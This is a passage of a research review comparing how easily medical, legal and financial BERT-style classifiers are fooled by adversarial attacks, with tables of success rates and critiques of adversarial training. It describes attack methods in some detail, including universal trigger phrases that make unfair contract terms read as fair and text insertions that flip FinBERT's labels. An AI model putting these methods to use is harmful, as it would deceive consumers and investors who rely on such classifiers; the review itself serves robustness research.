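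Their tables are more mixed than that. On entity recognition, each version scored higher than the other after attack in three of the six tests. On sentence similarity, the first version did better in all three tests by one measure of correlation, but in only one by the other. The comparison also can't show an effect of tokenizer vocabulary, because both versions use BERT's vocabulary and differ only in the texts they trained on.

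### Is medical text easier to attack?

Medical text was no easier to attack than general text in a rough comparison based on Dirkson and colleagues' tests of BERT. This comparison concerns the effect of the text itself, separate from any effect of medical pre-training. The attack made BERT lose 36.3% of the names it had recognised in news articles and 42.2% of those in online discussions, compared with 20.2% and 38.8% on the two medical datasets. The lowest figure partly reflects an easier task, since that dataset marks only diseases and the model can't mistake one type of name for another.

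Replacing the name itself was far more effective. For each name, this second attack tried up to 50 others of the same type, such as changing "clonazepam" to "lorazepam". Both are anti-epileptic drugs, so the correct answer remains "chemical". BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT all failed on more than 99% of the medical names they had previously recognised. BERT's failure rates on general text were 97.5% and 89.5%. On the medical datasets, the replacements that worked were rarer in the training data than the original names, so such a model might well miss the name of a new drug.

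### Four medical models without a general control

Moradi and Samwald covered more tasks than Mondal, but all four of their models were specialised. Scores fell by an average of 21 points under character-level changes and 18.9 under word-level ones, though the falls varied across the five tasks. The largest falls, 25.2 and 22.8 points, were on a task in which the model assigns each sentence of a research abstract a role, such as background, method or result. The next table converts the falls into attack success rates, averaged over the models and attacks. It omits the sentence-similarity task, which has no right or wrong labels.

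| Task | Clean accuracy | Character-level success | Word-level success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of a sentence in an abstract | 92.0% | 27% | 25% |
| Questions about abstracts | 82.5% | 24% | 22% |
| Relation between a disease and a treatment | 90.8% | 23% | 20% |
| Whether one clinical sentence follows from another | 86.2% | 22% | 21% |

Moradi and Samwald suggest that simple tasks may be easier to attack than complex ones. The attack success rates fit this explanation less well than the drops in score do, because question answering was the hardest of the four tasks for the models but had the second-highest success rate under both kinds of change. Another possible explanation is that abstracts follow a fixed pattern that the sentence classifier has learned to rely on.

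They also recommend BioMed-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with further training on biomedical papers, as the most resilient of the four. It had the highest average score after attack, but it also had the highest score before. All four models lost 23% to 24% of their clean scores under character-level changes and 21% to 22% under word-level ones, so BioMed-RoBERTa was the best at the tasks but not noticeably harder to fool.

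This is surprising, because RoBERTa was by far the hardest model to fool in Mondal's comparison. Biomedical training may have removed RoBERTa's advantage, or the advantage may depend on Mondal's datasets. Attacking RoBERTa and BioMed-RoBERTa on the same medical texts could show which explanation is right, and it would also test how specialisation affects a stronger model than BERT.

A result from another study can't serve as the missing control, because studies differ in their texts, candidate sets and similarity filters. Moradi and Samwald, for instance, gave TextFooler word vectors from biomedical articles and used a BioBERT model as the similarity filter. Even for the same model, the success rate can double from one study to another. TextFooler succeeded 16% to 24% of the time against BioBERT and SciBERT on the four tasks in the table, but 41% of the time against BioBERT on case reports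 in Mondal's study. In the single-word study by Xu and colleagues, it succeeded against a general BERT on 65% of news items, but the gap between that figure and the table's doesn't show that medical classifiers are harder to fool.

### Why the gains from adversarial training look too large

Moradi and Samwald then fine-tuned the models again on a mix of original and altered texts. Scores on altered texts rose by 11.3 points on average, and those on original texts by 2.4. On the sentence-role task, training BioBERT on both typos and word swaps cut the average attack success rate from 26% to under 10%.

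The same attack methods produced the altered texts for both training and testing, so the gain partly reflects how well the models learned to handle those methods. An attacker could use a different method, against which the defence may be weaker. The defence by Xu and colleagues, for example, worked far better against the attack it was designed for than against TextFooler.

Moradi and Samwald's results do suggest that training on one kind of alteration can help against another. When they trained BioBERT on typos alone for the disease-and-treatment task, its average score over typos and word swaps rose from 70.7% to 84.1%. If the score on word swaps had stayed at 71.8%, the score on typos would have to have been 96.4%, which is higher than the model's 92.2% on unaltered text. The score on word swaps must therefore have risen too.

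That could mean that the model had learned to rely less on exact wording, or it could be an artefact of the test. An attack searches for changes that fool one particular model, so a retrained model will often get the old examples right even if it has new weaknesses. If "plaecbo" no longer fools the classifier, an attacker can keep trying until another misspelling does. Moradi and Samwald don't make clear whether they ran the attacks again on the retrained models. A fair test would run a new attack, not used in training, against the retrained model.

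Araujo and colleagues also trained models on the same kinds of alteration used to test them. Most scores rose a great deal. One model's score for recognising disease names with keyboard typos went from 0.36 to 0.70 (the maximum is 1). But training on an attack doesn't always improve the score against it. Training the same model on swapped letters lowered its score for chemical names with swapped letters from 0.73 to 0.64.

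### Chosen typos and random typos in hospital notes

Raja and Tuwani (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, attacked a classifier that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to discharge notes. The classifier was a convolutional network, a simpler design than BERT, and chose from the 50 most common codes. Their attack uses gradients to find the most influential word, tries every typo it can make in that word, and keeps the most damaging one before moving on to another word.

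They measured the share of correct codes among the five that the classifier ranked highest. This was 62% on unaltered notes.

| Words misspelt | Chosen by the attack | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| 20 | 46.2% | 57.4% |
| 30 | 37.7% | 56.7% |

The notes average about 1,400 words, so 30 typos change only about 2% of the words. A reader would probably attribute "tacheostomy" or "hypertnesion" to haste. Such typos are especially harmful to this classifier because it treats every word that appears fewer than three times in the training notes as the same unknown word, so it loses the information in most misspelled words. BERT would split a misspelled word into pieces, some of which might still hint at the original word.

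Raja and Tuwani conclude that clinical models are more susceptible than models trained on standard English, because doctors write quickly and their notes contain many typos and odd abbreviations. But they didn't test a general model, and the opposite argument seems at least as strong. A model trained on notes full of typos has already been exposed to them, and random typos did little harm in their tests. Their attack also needed the model's gradients and the correct codes, which a dishonest biller would not normally have for an insurer's software.

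*Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) tested random changes on three clinical models. When one random letter was removed from a word, ClinicalBERT's accuracy at judging whether one clinical sentence follows from another fell from 82.4% to 76.8%, losing 7% of its correct answers. In the later attack experiment, the same kind of model lost 17% to 22% of its correct answers on that task when an attack searched for harmful typos. Part of the difference may be because an attack can misspell several words.

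In the random-noise study, the researchers checked the labels after changes that could alter the meaning, such as deleting a word or adding "not". They read the altered texts, corrected labels that no longer fitted and discarded texts that no longer made sense, until they had 200 texts for each such change on each dataset. Few studies of attacks do this, perhaps because it is slow. But the study included no general model either, so it can't show whether clinical models handle noise worse than others do.

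### Newer tests

Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) avoid the label problem in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* by testing a classifier that labels medical articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. They replaced the names of diseases, drugs and body parts with others of the same kind, such as one cancer with another. The altered text describes a different illness but the same study design, so the correct label doesn't change.

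Replacing every disease and drug name and randomly deleting, inserting and swapping words caused the classifier to get 25.4% of its previously correct labels wrong. It had evidently learned to associate certain diseases and drugs with certain study designs. These changes were random, so an attacker who searched for the most damaging ones could probably cause more errors.

Replacing the medical names in half of the training articles with general markers such as "disorder" or "chemical" lowered the loss to 20.6% without reducing accuracy on unaltered articles. Adding a second technique, which discourages the model from encoding an article's topic, lowered it to 19.9%, but that technique made almost no difference by itself. These gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the test changed the same categories of names that the training had replaced. The study included no general model for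 comparison.

Most recent work on medical robustness tests language models that answer questions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) compared general models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 with medical ones, including BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, on reworded exam questions, and found both kinds fragile. Simple word substitutions generally did less harm than reordered sentences or misleading context. At least one substitution was unsound, replacing "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope".

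*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found a similar pattern in small language models. Putting medical terms into lay words lowered the open models' accuracy by 1.8 points on average and did not lower GPT-4.1-Nano's. Adding false information lowered their accuracy by 6.8 and 8.0 points, respectively. This suggests that replacing medical terms with synonyms, the core of an attack like BBAEG, may now be a weaker threat than it was to BioBERT. But the study used fixed rewordings, and an attack that tests many substitutes against the model would find more damaging ones.

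Model size can also distort these comparisons. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 models gave similar answers when the text mentioned a risk factor and the question then ruled it out. They describe the medical models as less consistent. In English and other widely used languages, the three medical models scored 0.66 to 0.73 for similarity, while the large open general models scored about 0.75. But the small general models scored only 0.63 to 0.69. At least one of the medical models is also fairly small, with 8 billion parameters, so the medical models' lower consistency may be due more to size than to medical specialization.

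Newer BERT-style models would allow a much fairer test. *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) introduced a medical version of ModernBERT, a recent general model. The medical version did better on unaltered text, for example scoring 0.977 against 0.968 on classifying health records (1 is perfect). Nobody appears to have compared the two under attack. Attacking both with BBAEG, with several fine-tuning runs each and experts to check the altered texts, would show whether BioBERT's extra fragility was specific to that model or a more general effect of medical pre-training.

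## Are legal classifiers easier to fool than general ones?

The few published tests suggest that legal classifiers are not easier to fool than general ones. Only one study appears to have run the same word-substitution attack on both. In that study, Legal-BERT was slightly harder to fool than a general BERT on three sets of court cases, though on two of them the difference is small enough to be chance. RoBERTa, another general model, was harder to fool than both. Other tests of legal classifiers make gentler changes to the text than a real attack would, or have no general model for comparison.

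### Three courts and four models

Raj and Devi (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement Systems*, fine-tuned four models on cases from three courts. For the European Court of Human Rights (1,619 words per text on average), the classifier predicts whether the Court found any violation. For the US Supreme Court (5,853 words), it predicts the area of law, such as civil rights or criminal procedure. For the Indian Supreme Court (3,208 words), it predicts whether the court accepted at least one of the petitions in a case.

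BERT, Legal-BERT and RoBERTa have an input limit, so Raj and Devi gave them only the last 512 tokens of each text, which worked best. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about a quarter of an average human rights case and 7% of an average US Supreme Court case. The fourth model, which they call hierarchical, reads the whole text. It cuts the text into overlapping pieces of 510 tokens, uses RoBERTa to turn each piece into a vector, and combines the vectors into one prediction.

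Their attack closely follows TextFooler. They tested the models on 1,000 altered texts, but didn't report how many queries the attack needed on such long documents. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, calculated from the models' accuracy before and after the attack.

| Model | Type | Human rights cases | US Supreme Court | Indian Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | general | 59 | 47 | 66 |
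| Legal-BERT | legal | 57 | 46 | 60 |
| RoBERTa | general | 55 | 42 | 45 |
| Hierarchical | general | 52 | 45 | 50 |

Raj and Devi's statement that BERT's accuracy fell the most and the hierarchical model's the least is true for the human rights cases, but on the US cases the hierarchical model lost slightly more points than any other. The hierarchical model is built on RoBERTa, so comparing it with plain RoBERTa gives some idea of the effect of reading the whole document. It was more accurate than plain RoBERTa on unaltered text from all three courts but easier to fool on two of them, possibly because an attacker has more words to work with when the classifier reads them all.

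### Did legal pre-training help?

Legal-BERT's training texts included European and American law but not Indian law, yet its lead over BERT is largest on the Indian cases. Raj and Devi attribute the lead to legal pre-training, but if they are right, it should be largest on the kinds of law that Legal-BERT learned from.

Legal-BERT was also the least accurate of the four models on unaltered Indian cases, scoring 63.4% to BERT's 67.2%. Raj and Devi blame the lack of Indian law in its training. *Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) supports this explanation, since further training on Indian law improved Legal-BERT's predictions for the same collection of cases. Unfamiliar law therefore seems to have made Legal-BERT less accurate than BERT but no easier to fool.

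RoBERTa's results are an even bigger problem for the explanation. It had no specifically legal pre-training, but it was harder to fool than Legal-BERT on all three sets, by 15 points on the Indian one. Raj and Devi credit the large amount of text it was trained on. The same could be true in medicine, where RoBERTa was also the hardest model to fool in Mondal's test, although BERT did better than two of the three specialised models there. How a model is pre-trained may matter more than whether the text is legal.

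### How much of the difference could be chance?

Raj and Devi give one figure for each model and court, with no repeat runs or margins of error. If each figure comes from 1,000 texts, a gap of up to five or six points between two success rates could easily come from the choice of texts. Legal-BERT's leads over BERT are 2.7, 1.2 and 6.3 points before rounding, and only the last is larger than that. RoBERTa's 15-point lead over Legal-BERT on the Indian cases is far larger. Fine-tuning the same model again could also change the results, and nobody measured by how much.

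Even the number of texts is uncertain, because BERT's accuracy after the attack on human rights cases was 33.12%, which can't be a share of exactly 1,000 texts. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarially Robust Neural Legal Judgement System* (2023), reports the same accuracies but gives the similarity threshold as 0.7 instead of 0.5 and limits the US task to four areas of law instead of 14. Both thresholds are lenient, given how well random words scored in Chiang and Lee's test.

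Comparisons between models also depend on whether the researchers attacked each model separately. Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Text Classification*, distinguish targeted tests, in which researchers search for new altered texts that fool each model, from static tests, in which they reuse texts that fooled another model. Suppose Raj and Devi had made all their altered texts by attacking BERT and then used them to test the other three models. BERT would look the most fragile even if all four were equally robust, because they would have chosen every substitute for its effect on BERT.

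They probably attacked each model separately, since their algorithm takes the target model as an input. But they write only that they fed 1,000 adversarial examples to the models, which could also mean they used the same set for all of them. Legal-BERT's small lead is hard to interpret without knowing which they did.

### Training on altered cases

Raj and Devi then tried adversarial training. Each model made three passes through the original cases, then seven through a mix of original and altered ones. The algorithm used the current version of the model to create new altered texts before each of those seven passes, so the model couldn't memorise one fixed set. The next table gives the attack success rates after this training, in percent.

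| Model | Human rights cases | US Supreme Court | Indian Supreme Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 26 | 24 | 17 |
| Legal-BERT | 22 | 32 | 15 |
| RoBERTa | 21 | 28 | 20 |
| Hierarchical | 17 | 21 | 19 |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 52% to 22%, while accuracy on unaltered text changed by at most 3.4 points. The hierarchical model's after-attack accuracy on human rights cases rose from 39% to 69%. To see whether extra data alone would help, the researchers also trained it on cases machine-translated into French and back. That raised this accuracy to only 46%, so most of the gain seems to come from the altered texts.

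After this training, Legal-BERT was easier to fool than BERT on the US cases, by 7 points before rounding, which suggests that legal pre-training does not give steady protection. On the Indian cases, Legal-BERT became the hardest of the four models to fool, with the attack overturning the smallest share of its correct answers. Raj and Devi call its performance there unsatisfactory because its accuracy after the attack was the lowest, at 52%, but its clean accuracy was also the lowest, at 61%.

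As in the medical studies, these gains probably overstate the protection, because the researchers trained and tested with the same attack. Raj and Devi write that they tested the retrained models with 1,000 adversarial examples "as earlier", which could mean the same texts or the same procedure. If they reused the old texts, they didn't test the retrained models against attacks aimed at their new weaknesses. *Towards Robustness of Neural Legal Judgement System*, a thesis from the same institute, extends the approach to models that learn from only a few labelled cases.

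### Two altered sentences

The paper prints two short excerpts from Indian cases that the attack altered during BERT's training. In one, "failed to tell Gaud" became "faulted to tell Gaud". In the other, "the statement of the appellant" became "the statements of the appellant". The first change is bad English, and the second is barely noticeable. A lawyer probably wouldn't think either should affect the outcome of the appeal.

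That doesn't settle whether the other altered texts were sound. According to the earlier version of the paper, the attack could change up to 20% of the words, or more than 300 in an average human rights case. No lawyer checked the results. The labels in these tasks are also unusual because they record what a real court decided. No edit can change that record, but the edited facts could call for a different decision from the same court.

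The first excerpt was already damaged before the attack. The original reads "He companyld number possibly have failed", where a faulty find-and-replace evidently turned "could not" into "companyld number". If such errors run through the Indian dataset, they may partly explain why all four models were least accurate on it.

### Hiding one word at a time

A second comparison also favours Legal-BERT over BERT, though it uses a much weaker test. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge is Power*, replaced single words with a blank and recorded how often the prediction changed. They tested the models on human rights cases with two sets of labels (the articles the Court found violated and those the applicants said were violated) and on contract provisions with 100 possible topics. The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed.

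| Model | Type | Violations found | Violations alleged | Contract provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | general | 0.73 | 0.77 | 16.0 |
| RoBERTa | general | 0.78 | 1.04 | 20.9 |
| Longformer | general, long texts | 18.11 | 13.93 | 21.1 |
| BigBird | general, long texts | 16.65 | 14.37 | 18.4 |
| CaseLaw-BERT | legal | 0.55 | 0.58 | 13.9 |
| Legal-BERT | legal | 0.34 | 0.47 | 11.3 |

Both legal models changed their predictions less often than BERT on all three tasks. RoBERTa changed its predictions more often than BERT, so its advantage in Raj and Devi's test didn't appear in this one. The two models built for long documents were far less stable than the rest on the human rights cases, and the paper doesn't explain why.

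These percentages differ from attack success rates because they include changes to predictions that were already wrong, and because nobody searched for the most damaging word. Even a tiny percentage can leave room for an attacker. If the figures count each hidden word separately, a 390-word passage would contain on average about 1.3 words that change Legal-BERT's prediction when hidden, and 2.8 that change BERT's. Most of those words are probably in a minority of borderline passages.

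Some of the changed predictions are also reasonable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out that a contract provision may belong under "agriculture" because of a word such as "vegetables", and that even a person would struggle to classify it with that word hidden. Other changes are clearly mistakes. In one human rights case, hiding an opening square bracket made Legal-BERT predict violations of five articles instead of none. They state that irrelevant changes alter at least 14.40% of Legal-BERT's judgments, but their table has no figure above 0.34% for that model on violations found by the Court.

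### Putting legal language into plain words

In *BayesJudge*, Azam, Razzak and colleagues (2024) tested models on 2,400 statements, some of which overrule an earlier decision. They trained the models on the original wording and used ChatGPT to paraphrase the test statements in simpler language. Legal-BERT lost 12% of its correct answers and a general BERT lost 15%. A second legal BERT, trained on American court decisions, lost 10%, but Legal-RoBERTa lost 23%. The study didn't include a general RoBERTa, so Legal-RoBERTa's poor result could come from its legal training or from something else about the model.

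The ranking also depended on how the researchers trained the models. Their method, BayesJudge, randomly switches off parts of the network during prediction and uses the spread of the answers to show how uncertain the model is. With this method, Legal-BERT lost 7%, BERT 9%, the second legal BERT 10% and Legal-RoBERTa 12%. BERT had been less robust than both legal BERTs, but it was now slightly more robust than the second.

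A fixed paraphrase is milder than an attack, but it can still change the correct label. In one example, "disapprove the decisions of the fourth district" became "disagree with the decisions of the fourth district". A higher court that disapproves a lower court's decision rejects it as a precedent, but a court can disagree with a decision and leave it standing. A model that stops labelling the sentence as overruling may therefore be responding correctly to the new wording, and models with more legal training might do this more often.

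### Adding a phrase to an unfair contract term

The most damaging published attack on a legal classifier inserts words instead of replacing them. In *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned Legal-BERT to find unfair clauses in online platforms' terms of service. Companies write these terms themselves and have a reason to want their unfair clauses labelled fair.

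The researchers looked for a trigger, a short phrase that makes the model mislabel almost any clause it is added to. Their search starts with placeholder words and uses the model's gradients to find better ones. One trigger, "may vote against", changed the label of a clause about which courts have jurisdiction from unfair to fair, even though the phrase makes no sense there. An eight-token trigger cut the share of unfair clauses detected from 80.1% to 16.9%, an attack success rate of 79%.

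Finding a trigger this way requires a copy of the model, but using it on a new clause takes no queries. Xu, Broda and colleagues also made a trigger without access to the model, using the eight words most strongly associated with fair clauses in the training data. This trigger lowered detection to about 60%, an attack success rate of roughly 25%. Because the training data are public, a company could prepare such a phrase without querying the classifier.

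People can often spot the added words. The researchers asked 19 volunteers to find the altered sentence among four, and triggers containing word fragments were the easiest to notice. Triggers without fragments were somewhat less effective. The study didn't test a general model for comparison, so the 79% doesn't show that legal pre-training made the classifier easier to fool. The researchers note that an earlier study used the same method to cut a different classifier's accuracy to 1%, lower than they got with Legal-BERT.

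### When the prediction ought to change

A classifier can also resist word changes by ignoring facts that matter. An, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?*, tested for this with Chinese criminal cases. They added a fact that changes the correct charge and counted how often the model still predicted the original charge. For example, forcible seizure becomes robbery if the offender was armed. They compared a general BERT with Lawformer, a model pre-trained on Chinese legal cases, using 200 cases for each pair of charges.

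| Added fact | Old charge | New charge | BERT kept the old charge | Lawformer kept the old charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed with a knife | forcible seizure | robbery | 14.5% | 48.0% |
| Armed with a baton | forcible seizure | robbery | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Hurt pursuers with a switchblade | theft | robbery | 26.0% | 33.5% |
| Sprayed guards with pepper | theft | robbery | 88.0% | 59.5% |
| Road closed for construction | traffic accident | negligent homicide | 79.5% | 97.5% |
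| Road with sewer repairs | traffic accident | negligent homicide | 96.0% | 98.0% |

Lawformer did worse than BERT in four of the six tests, even though it was slightly more accurate on unaltered cases (91.0% against 90.4%). Both models recognised a knife much more often than a baton, so they seem to have learned common phrases more than the legal rule about weapons. When the researchers deleted every sentence describing the criminal conduct, both models still predicted the same charge about 70% of the time.

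In a word-substitution test, this insensitivity would count as robustness. A model that gives the same prediction whether a case involves a knife or no weapon will also be unaffected by many harmless synonyms. The slightly lower attack success rates against Legal-BERT could therefore reflect either a better grasp of legal wording or less sensitivity to it, and Raj and Devi didn't run a test to distinguish the two.

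### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent tests of legal robustness mostly cover large language models, as in *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) and *Which Changes Matter?* (2026). There is little new evidence on smaller fine-tuned classifiers. *Efficient Prompt Optimisation for Legal Text Classification with Proxy Prompt Evaluator* (2025) still cites the 2022 trigger attack to show that detectors of unfair terms are sensitive to wording.

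The models for a better comparison already exist. *LLMs for Law* (2025) evaluates ten legal models, including Legal-BERT, on three contract tasks, one of which is finding unfair terms. Contract clauses are short, so attacking all ten models and a few general ones would take far fewer queries with clauses than with court judgments. A lawyer could also more easily check whether each altered clause still deserved its label.

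## Does formulaic language make a classifier fragile?

Formulaic language probably makes a classifier rely more on a few cues, but researchers don't yet know whether this makes it easier to fool. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where news reports repeat patterns such as "profit rose to X from Y" and researchers have attacked FinBERT in several ways. FinBERT often seems to label a sentence by a word such as "rose" or "fell", even when the rest of the sentence turns good news into bad. It is less clear whether fixed phrasing caused this problem or whether a general model would avoid it.

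### One cue or several

A classifier can do well on formulaic text without learning much. If almost every training sentence containing "rose" is good news, the classifier can get nearly all of them right by treating "rose" as positive and ignoring what rose. This fails when a sentence reports that costs rose. Computer scientists call it shortcut learning when a model picks up a pattern that works on its training data but isn't what the task is about.

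Dictionary-based classifiers, which only count words from a list, depend most on fixed wording, and they are still common in finance. To fool one, an attacker only has to give the same bad news without the listed words. In *Sentiment Spin*, Leippold (2023) used GPT-3 to reword negative sentences from financial news, and the new versions fooled keyword-based methods nearly 99% of the time.

But fixed phrasing can also protect a classifier, because formulaic texts tend to repeat themselves. Suppose a classifier keeps its label as long as one cue for it remains, and an attacker can find a working substitute for any given cue 60% of the time. For a text with *k* different cues:

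success rate = 0.6ᵏ

The attack succeeds on 60% of texts with one cue, 22% of those with three and 8% of those with five. These rates assume the cues are different words. If a judgment uses "appeal dismissed" five times, one good substitute works in all five places, so the success rate stays at 60% and the attacker has to make more changes. An attacker can also leave the old cues alone and add a stronger one, such as one of the few words with high flip capability in the single-word study.

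Formulaic language should therefore make classifiers most fragile on short texts. A sentence from a company's results may have only one word that shows whether the news is good, while a long court judgment usually has several words that indicate how it should be classified.

### Two ways to fail

A shortcut can make a classifier change its label when the meaning has stayed the same, or keep its label when the meaning has reversed. The invented example below shows both errors for a classifier that uses only the verb and has learned that "narrowed" and "rose" are good and "fell" is bad.

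| Original | Altered version | Correct label | Label from the verb alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The net loss narrowed | The net loss fell | stays positive | changes to negative |
| Operating profit rose | Operating costs rose | changes to negative | stays positive |

The attack success rate measures only the error in the first row. A classifier that labeled every sentence positive would have an attack success rate of zero but would get every reversed sentence wrong. Making a model less sensitive to wording can reduce one error and increase the other, so a fair test of a financial classifier needs both kinds of altered sentence.

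### Rewording that keeps the meaning

In *Battle of Transformers*, Turetken and Leippold (2024) attacked FinBERT and FinGPT, a larger language model adapted to finance, by rewording whole sentences. According to their abstract, the attack changed the predictions for "a substantial proportion" of sentences in three datasets. The abstract gives no accuracies, so the following figures come from tommijohnsen's newsletter review of the published version, *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*. On Financial PhraseBank, a set of about 5,000 labelled sentences from financial news, FinBERT's accuracy fell from 97.2% to 71.0% (an attack success rate of 27%) and FinGPT's from 99.2% to 78.5% (21%).

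For each sentence, the attack asks GPT-4o for 25 paraphrases and gives each one a score:

score = similarity to the original according to GPT-4o ÷ similarity according to the target model

The attack scores each paraphrase by dividing GPT-4o's similarity rating by the similarity measured from FinBERT's vectors, so values of 0.95 and 0.60 give a score of 1.58, while 0.95 for both gives 1. It tries up to three of the highest-scoring paraphrases, after GPT-4o has checked that the sentiment is the same. The review calls this a black-box attack because it needs no gradients, but the abstract's term, white-box, is more accurate because the attack needs the target's internal vectors.

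According to the review, the models failed in three recurring situations. They often missed a rise or fall when the sentence gave two figures without a word such as "up" or "down". FinBERT also labelled sentences negative when they said a net loss "fell" instead of "narrowed", and when they forecast that sales would "fall between" two figures.

One of the review's examples doesn't fit this explanation. The original sentence reported that operating profit "rose 10 percent to EUR 566 million from EUR 515 million", which a model can correctly label positive. The model labeled the paraphrase, "increased to EUR 566 million, up from EUR 515 million", neutral, although "increased" and "up" both show the direction. It may have relied on the percentage, which the paraphrase omits, or on something less obvious.

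The fall in accuracy may also overstate what the attack achieved. Both models had trained on Financial PhraseBank, so they had an advantage on the original sentences that they didn't have on any paraphrase. Testing them on paraphrases picked at random would show how much of the fall came from new wording and how much from the attacker's choice of paraphrases. GPT-4o also checked the paraphrases it had written, so it could have missed its own mistakes.

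The two models made different kinds of errors. FinGPT mostly switched from positive to neutral, and its flips from positive to negative stayed below 11%. FinBERT's flips from positive to negative exceeded 20% on Financial PhraseBank. An investment fund trading on these labels would miss an opportunity if a positive label became neutral, but would bet in the wrong direction if it became negative. Can Türetken's master's thesis on the same kind of attack, *An Adversarial Attack Approach on Financial LLMs Driven by Embedding-Similarity Optimization* (2024), also found more damage to FinBERT, with a mean absolute error of up to 0.67 compared with 0.48 for FinGPT.

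An outsider would struggle to use this attack on a fund. klementoninvesting, in *tripping up sentiment indicators*, points out that trading programs usually take their text from official news feeds or Twitter, so an attacker would have to break into the feed. But a company could use the attack in its own announcements without breaking into the feed.

### Adding text instead of changing it

The highest success rate against FinBERT comes from ChameleonAttack, which adds text to the input (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Semantics-Preserving Adversarial Attacks on Event-Driven Stock Prediction Models*). It uses the target model's gradients to find a string of tokens that changes the output when placed after the original text. The string is usually gibberish, so a second language model turns it into fluent English.

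The study's headline figure of 93.4% is for one model on one category, FinBERT on positive tweets. The study covers two sets of social media posts as well as Financial PhraseBank, and includes two general models. The table gives the average success rate over all eight categories of text. These rates are percentages of all texts, including any the model already got wrong, so they are only roughly comparable with the attack success rates elsewhere. GCG is an earlier attack that also adds text.

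| Model | Type | TextFooler | GCG | ChameleonAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | general | 11 | 70 | 89 |
| RoBERTa | general | 14 | 60 | 85 |
| FinBERT | financial | 7 | 75 | 92 |
| FinGPT | financial | 9 | 77 | 91 |

The financial models were easier to fool when the attack added text and harder to fool when it swapped words. This may be because financial training teaches a model to recognise synonyms but also makes it respond more strongly to financial cues, which added text can supply. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The TextFooler results are also hard to reconcile with other studies. They are very low, and RoBERTa was the easiest model to fool here, whereas it was the hardest in Mondal's medical test and harder to fool than BERT or Legal-BERT in Raj and Devi's legal test.

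It is also unclear how often the original label was still correct after the text was altered. If a sentence such as "Management expects a difficult year" is added after "Profit rose 10%", a reader might reasonably call the result neutral or negative. A language model rated the altered texts 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, and their average similarity to the originals was 0.85. That similarity score is weak evidence, since Chiang and Lee found that sentences with random substitutions mostly scored above 0.80.

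The content of the added text matters. When Liu and colleagues replaced the gradient search with a random one, the attack's success rate against FinBERT on Financial PhraseBank fell from 92.5% to 12.3%. Adversarial training reduced the 92.5% rate only to 75.0%.

### Reversing the meaning

Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, tested the opposite error. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model from Google, to pick out sentences that named a company and gave a figure for its performance. Gemini then used a fixed list to replace financial terms with their opposites, such as "profit" with "loss" and "revenue" with "cost", and left the names and numbers unchanged. The attack succeeds when FinBERT's label stays the same.

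FinBERT kept its label for 288 of 317 sentences, or 90.85%. It still labeled the news positive when Neste Oil's operating "profit" of EUR 145 million, up from 112 million, became an operating "cost", and negative when an Austrian company's falling "earnings" became falling "losses". Its label did change when a growing operating profit at the Finnish company Marimekko became a growing loss.

Not every swap reverses the sentiment. FinBERT had labelled four of the original sentences neutral, and the opposite of neutral news is presumably still neutral, yet three of these are among the 288 failures. Rising costs can be a normal part of growth, so "neutral" might be a fair label for some altered sentences. Other sentences may contain a second piece of news that the swap doesn't change. Cioboata and Bildea don't report any check by human readers.

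The main result would hold even with a fairly high error rate, though. Suppose half of the swaps, 158 sentences, didn't change the correct label, and FinBERT was right to keep its label on all of them. It would still have kept the wrong label on 130 of the other 159 sentences, or 82%.

Cioboata and Bildea suggest that FinBERT learned templates from repetitive financial news. This can't be the full explanation, because they also note that a report of falling losses is almost always good news, and a model that had fully learned that formula would classify the altered sentence correctly. FinBERT seems to have learned only part of it, perhaps because "losses fell" is much rarer in its training text than "profits fell". Cioboata and Bildea also describe the model's attention as fixed on verbs and numbers, but they leave measuring attention on the swapped words to future work.

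They had no general model for comparison, and they list testing one as a next step. The problem is unlikely to be unique to specialised models. When An and colleagues altered Chinese criminal cases, a general BERT model also often kept predicting the original charge after a new fact should have changed it.

Together with Liu and colleagues' results, the experiment suggests another explanation for FinBERT's resistance to word swaps, which is that the model rarely reacts to small changes in wording, even when they change the meaning. TextFooler's swaps, which are supposed to preserve meaning, changed FinBERT's label about 7% of the time, and reversing a key term changed it about 9% of the time. The texts and methods differ, but both figures are consistent with this explanation.

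### Predicting which sentences will flip

Some sentences are much easier to flip than others, and *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives a way to predict which. The paper compares FinBERT with a general model that measures similarity in meaning. Each model turns a sentence into a vector, and rewording the sentence moves both vectors. An attacker wants a paraphrase that moves the general model's vector very little and FinBERT's a lot.

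For small changes, the largest possible ratio between the two squared movements is a quantity called a generalised eigenvalue. A high value means that a slight change in meaning can move FinBERT's vector a long way. But movement alone doesn't change the label, since the vector also has to cross the boundary between two labels. The study's main score therefore counts only movement towards that boundary:

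*Z* = distance to the boundary ÷ movement towards it per unit of change in meaning

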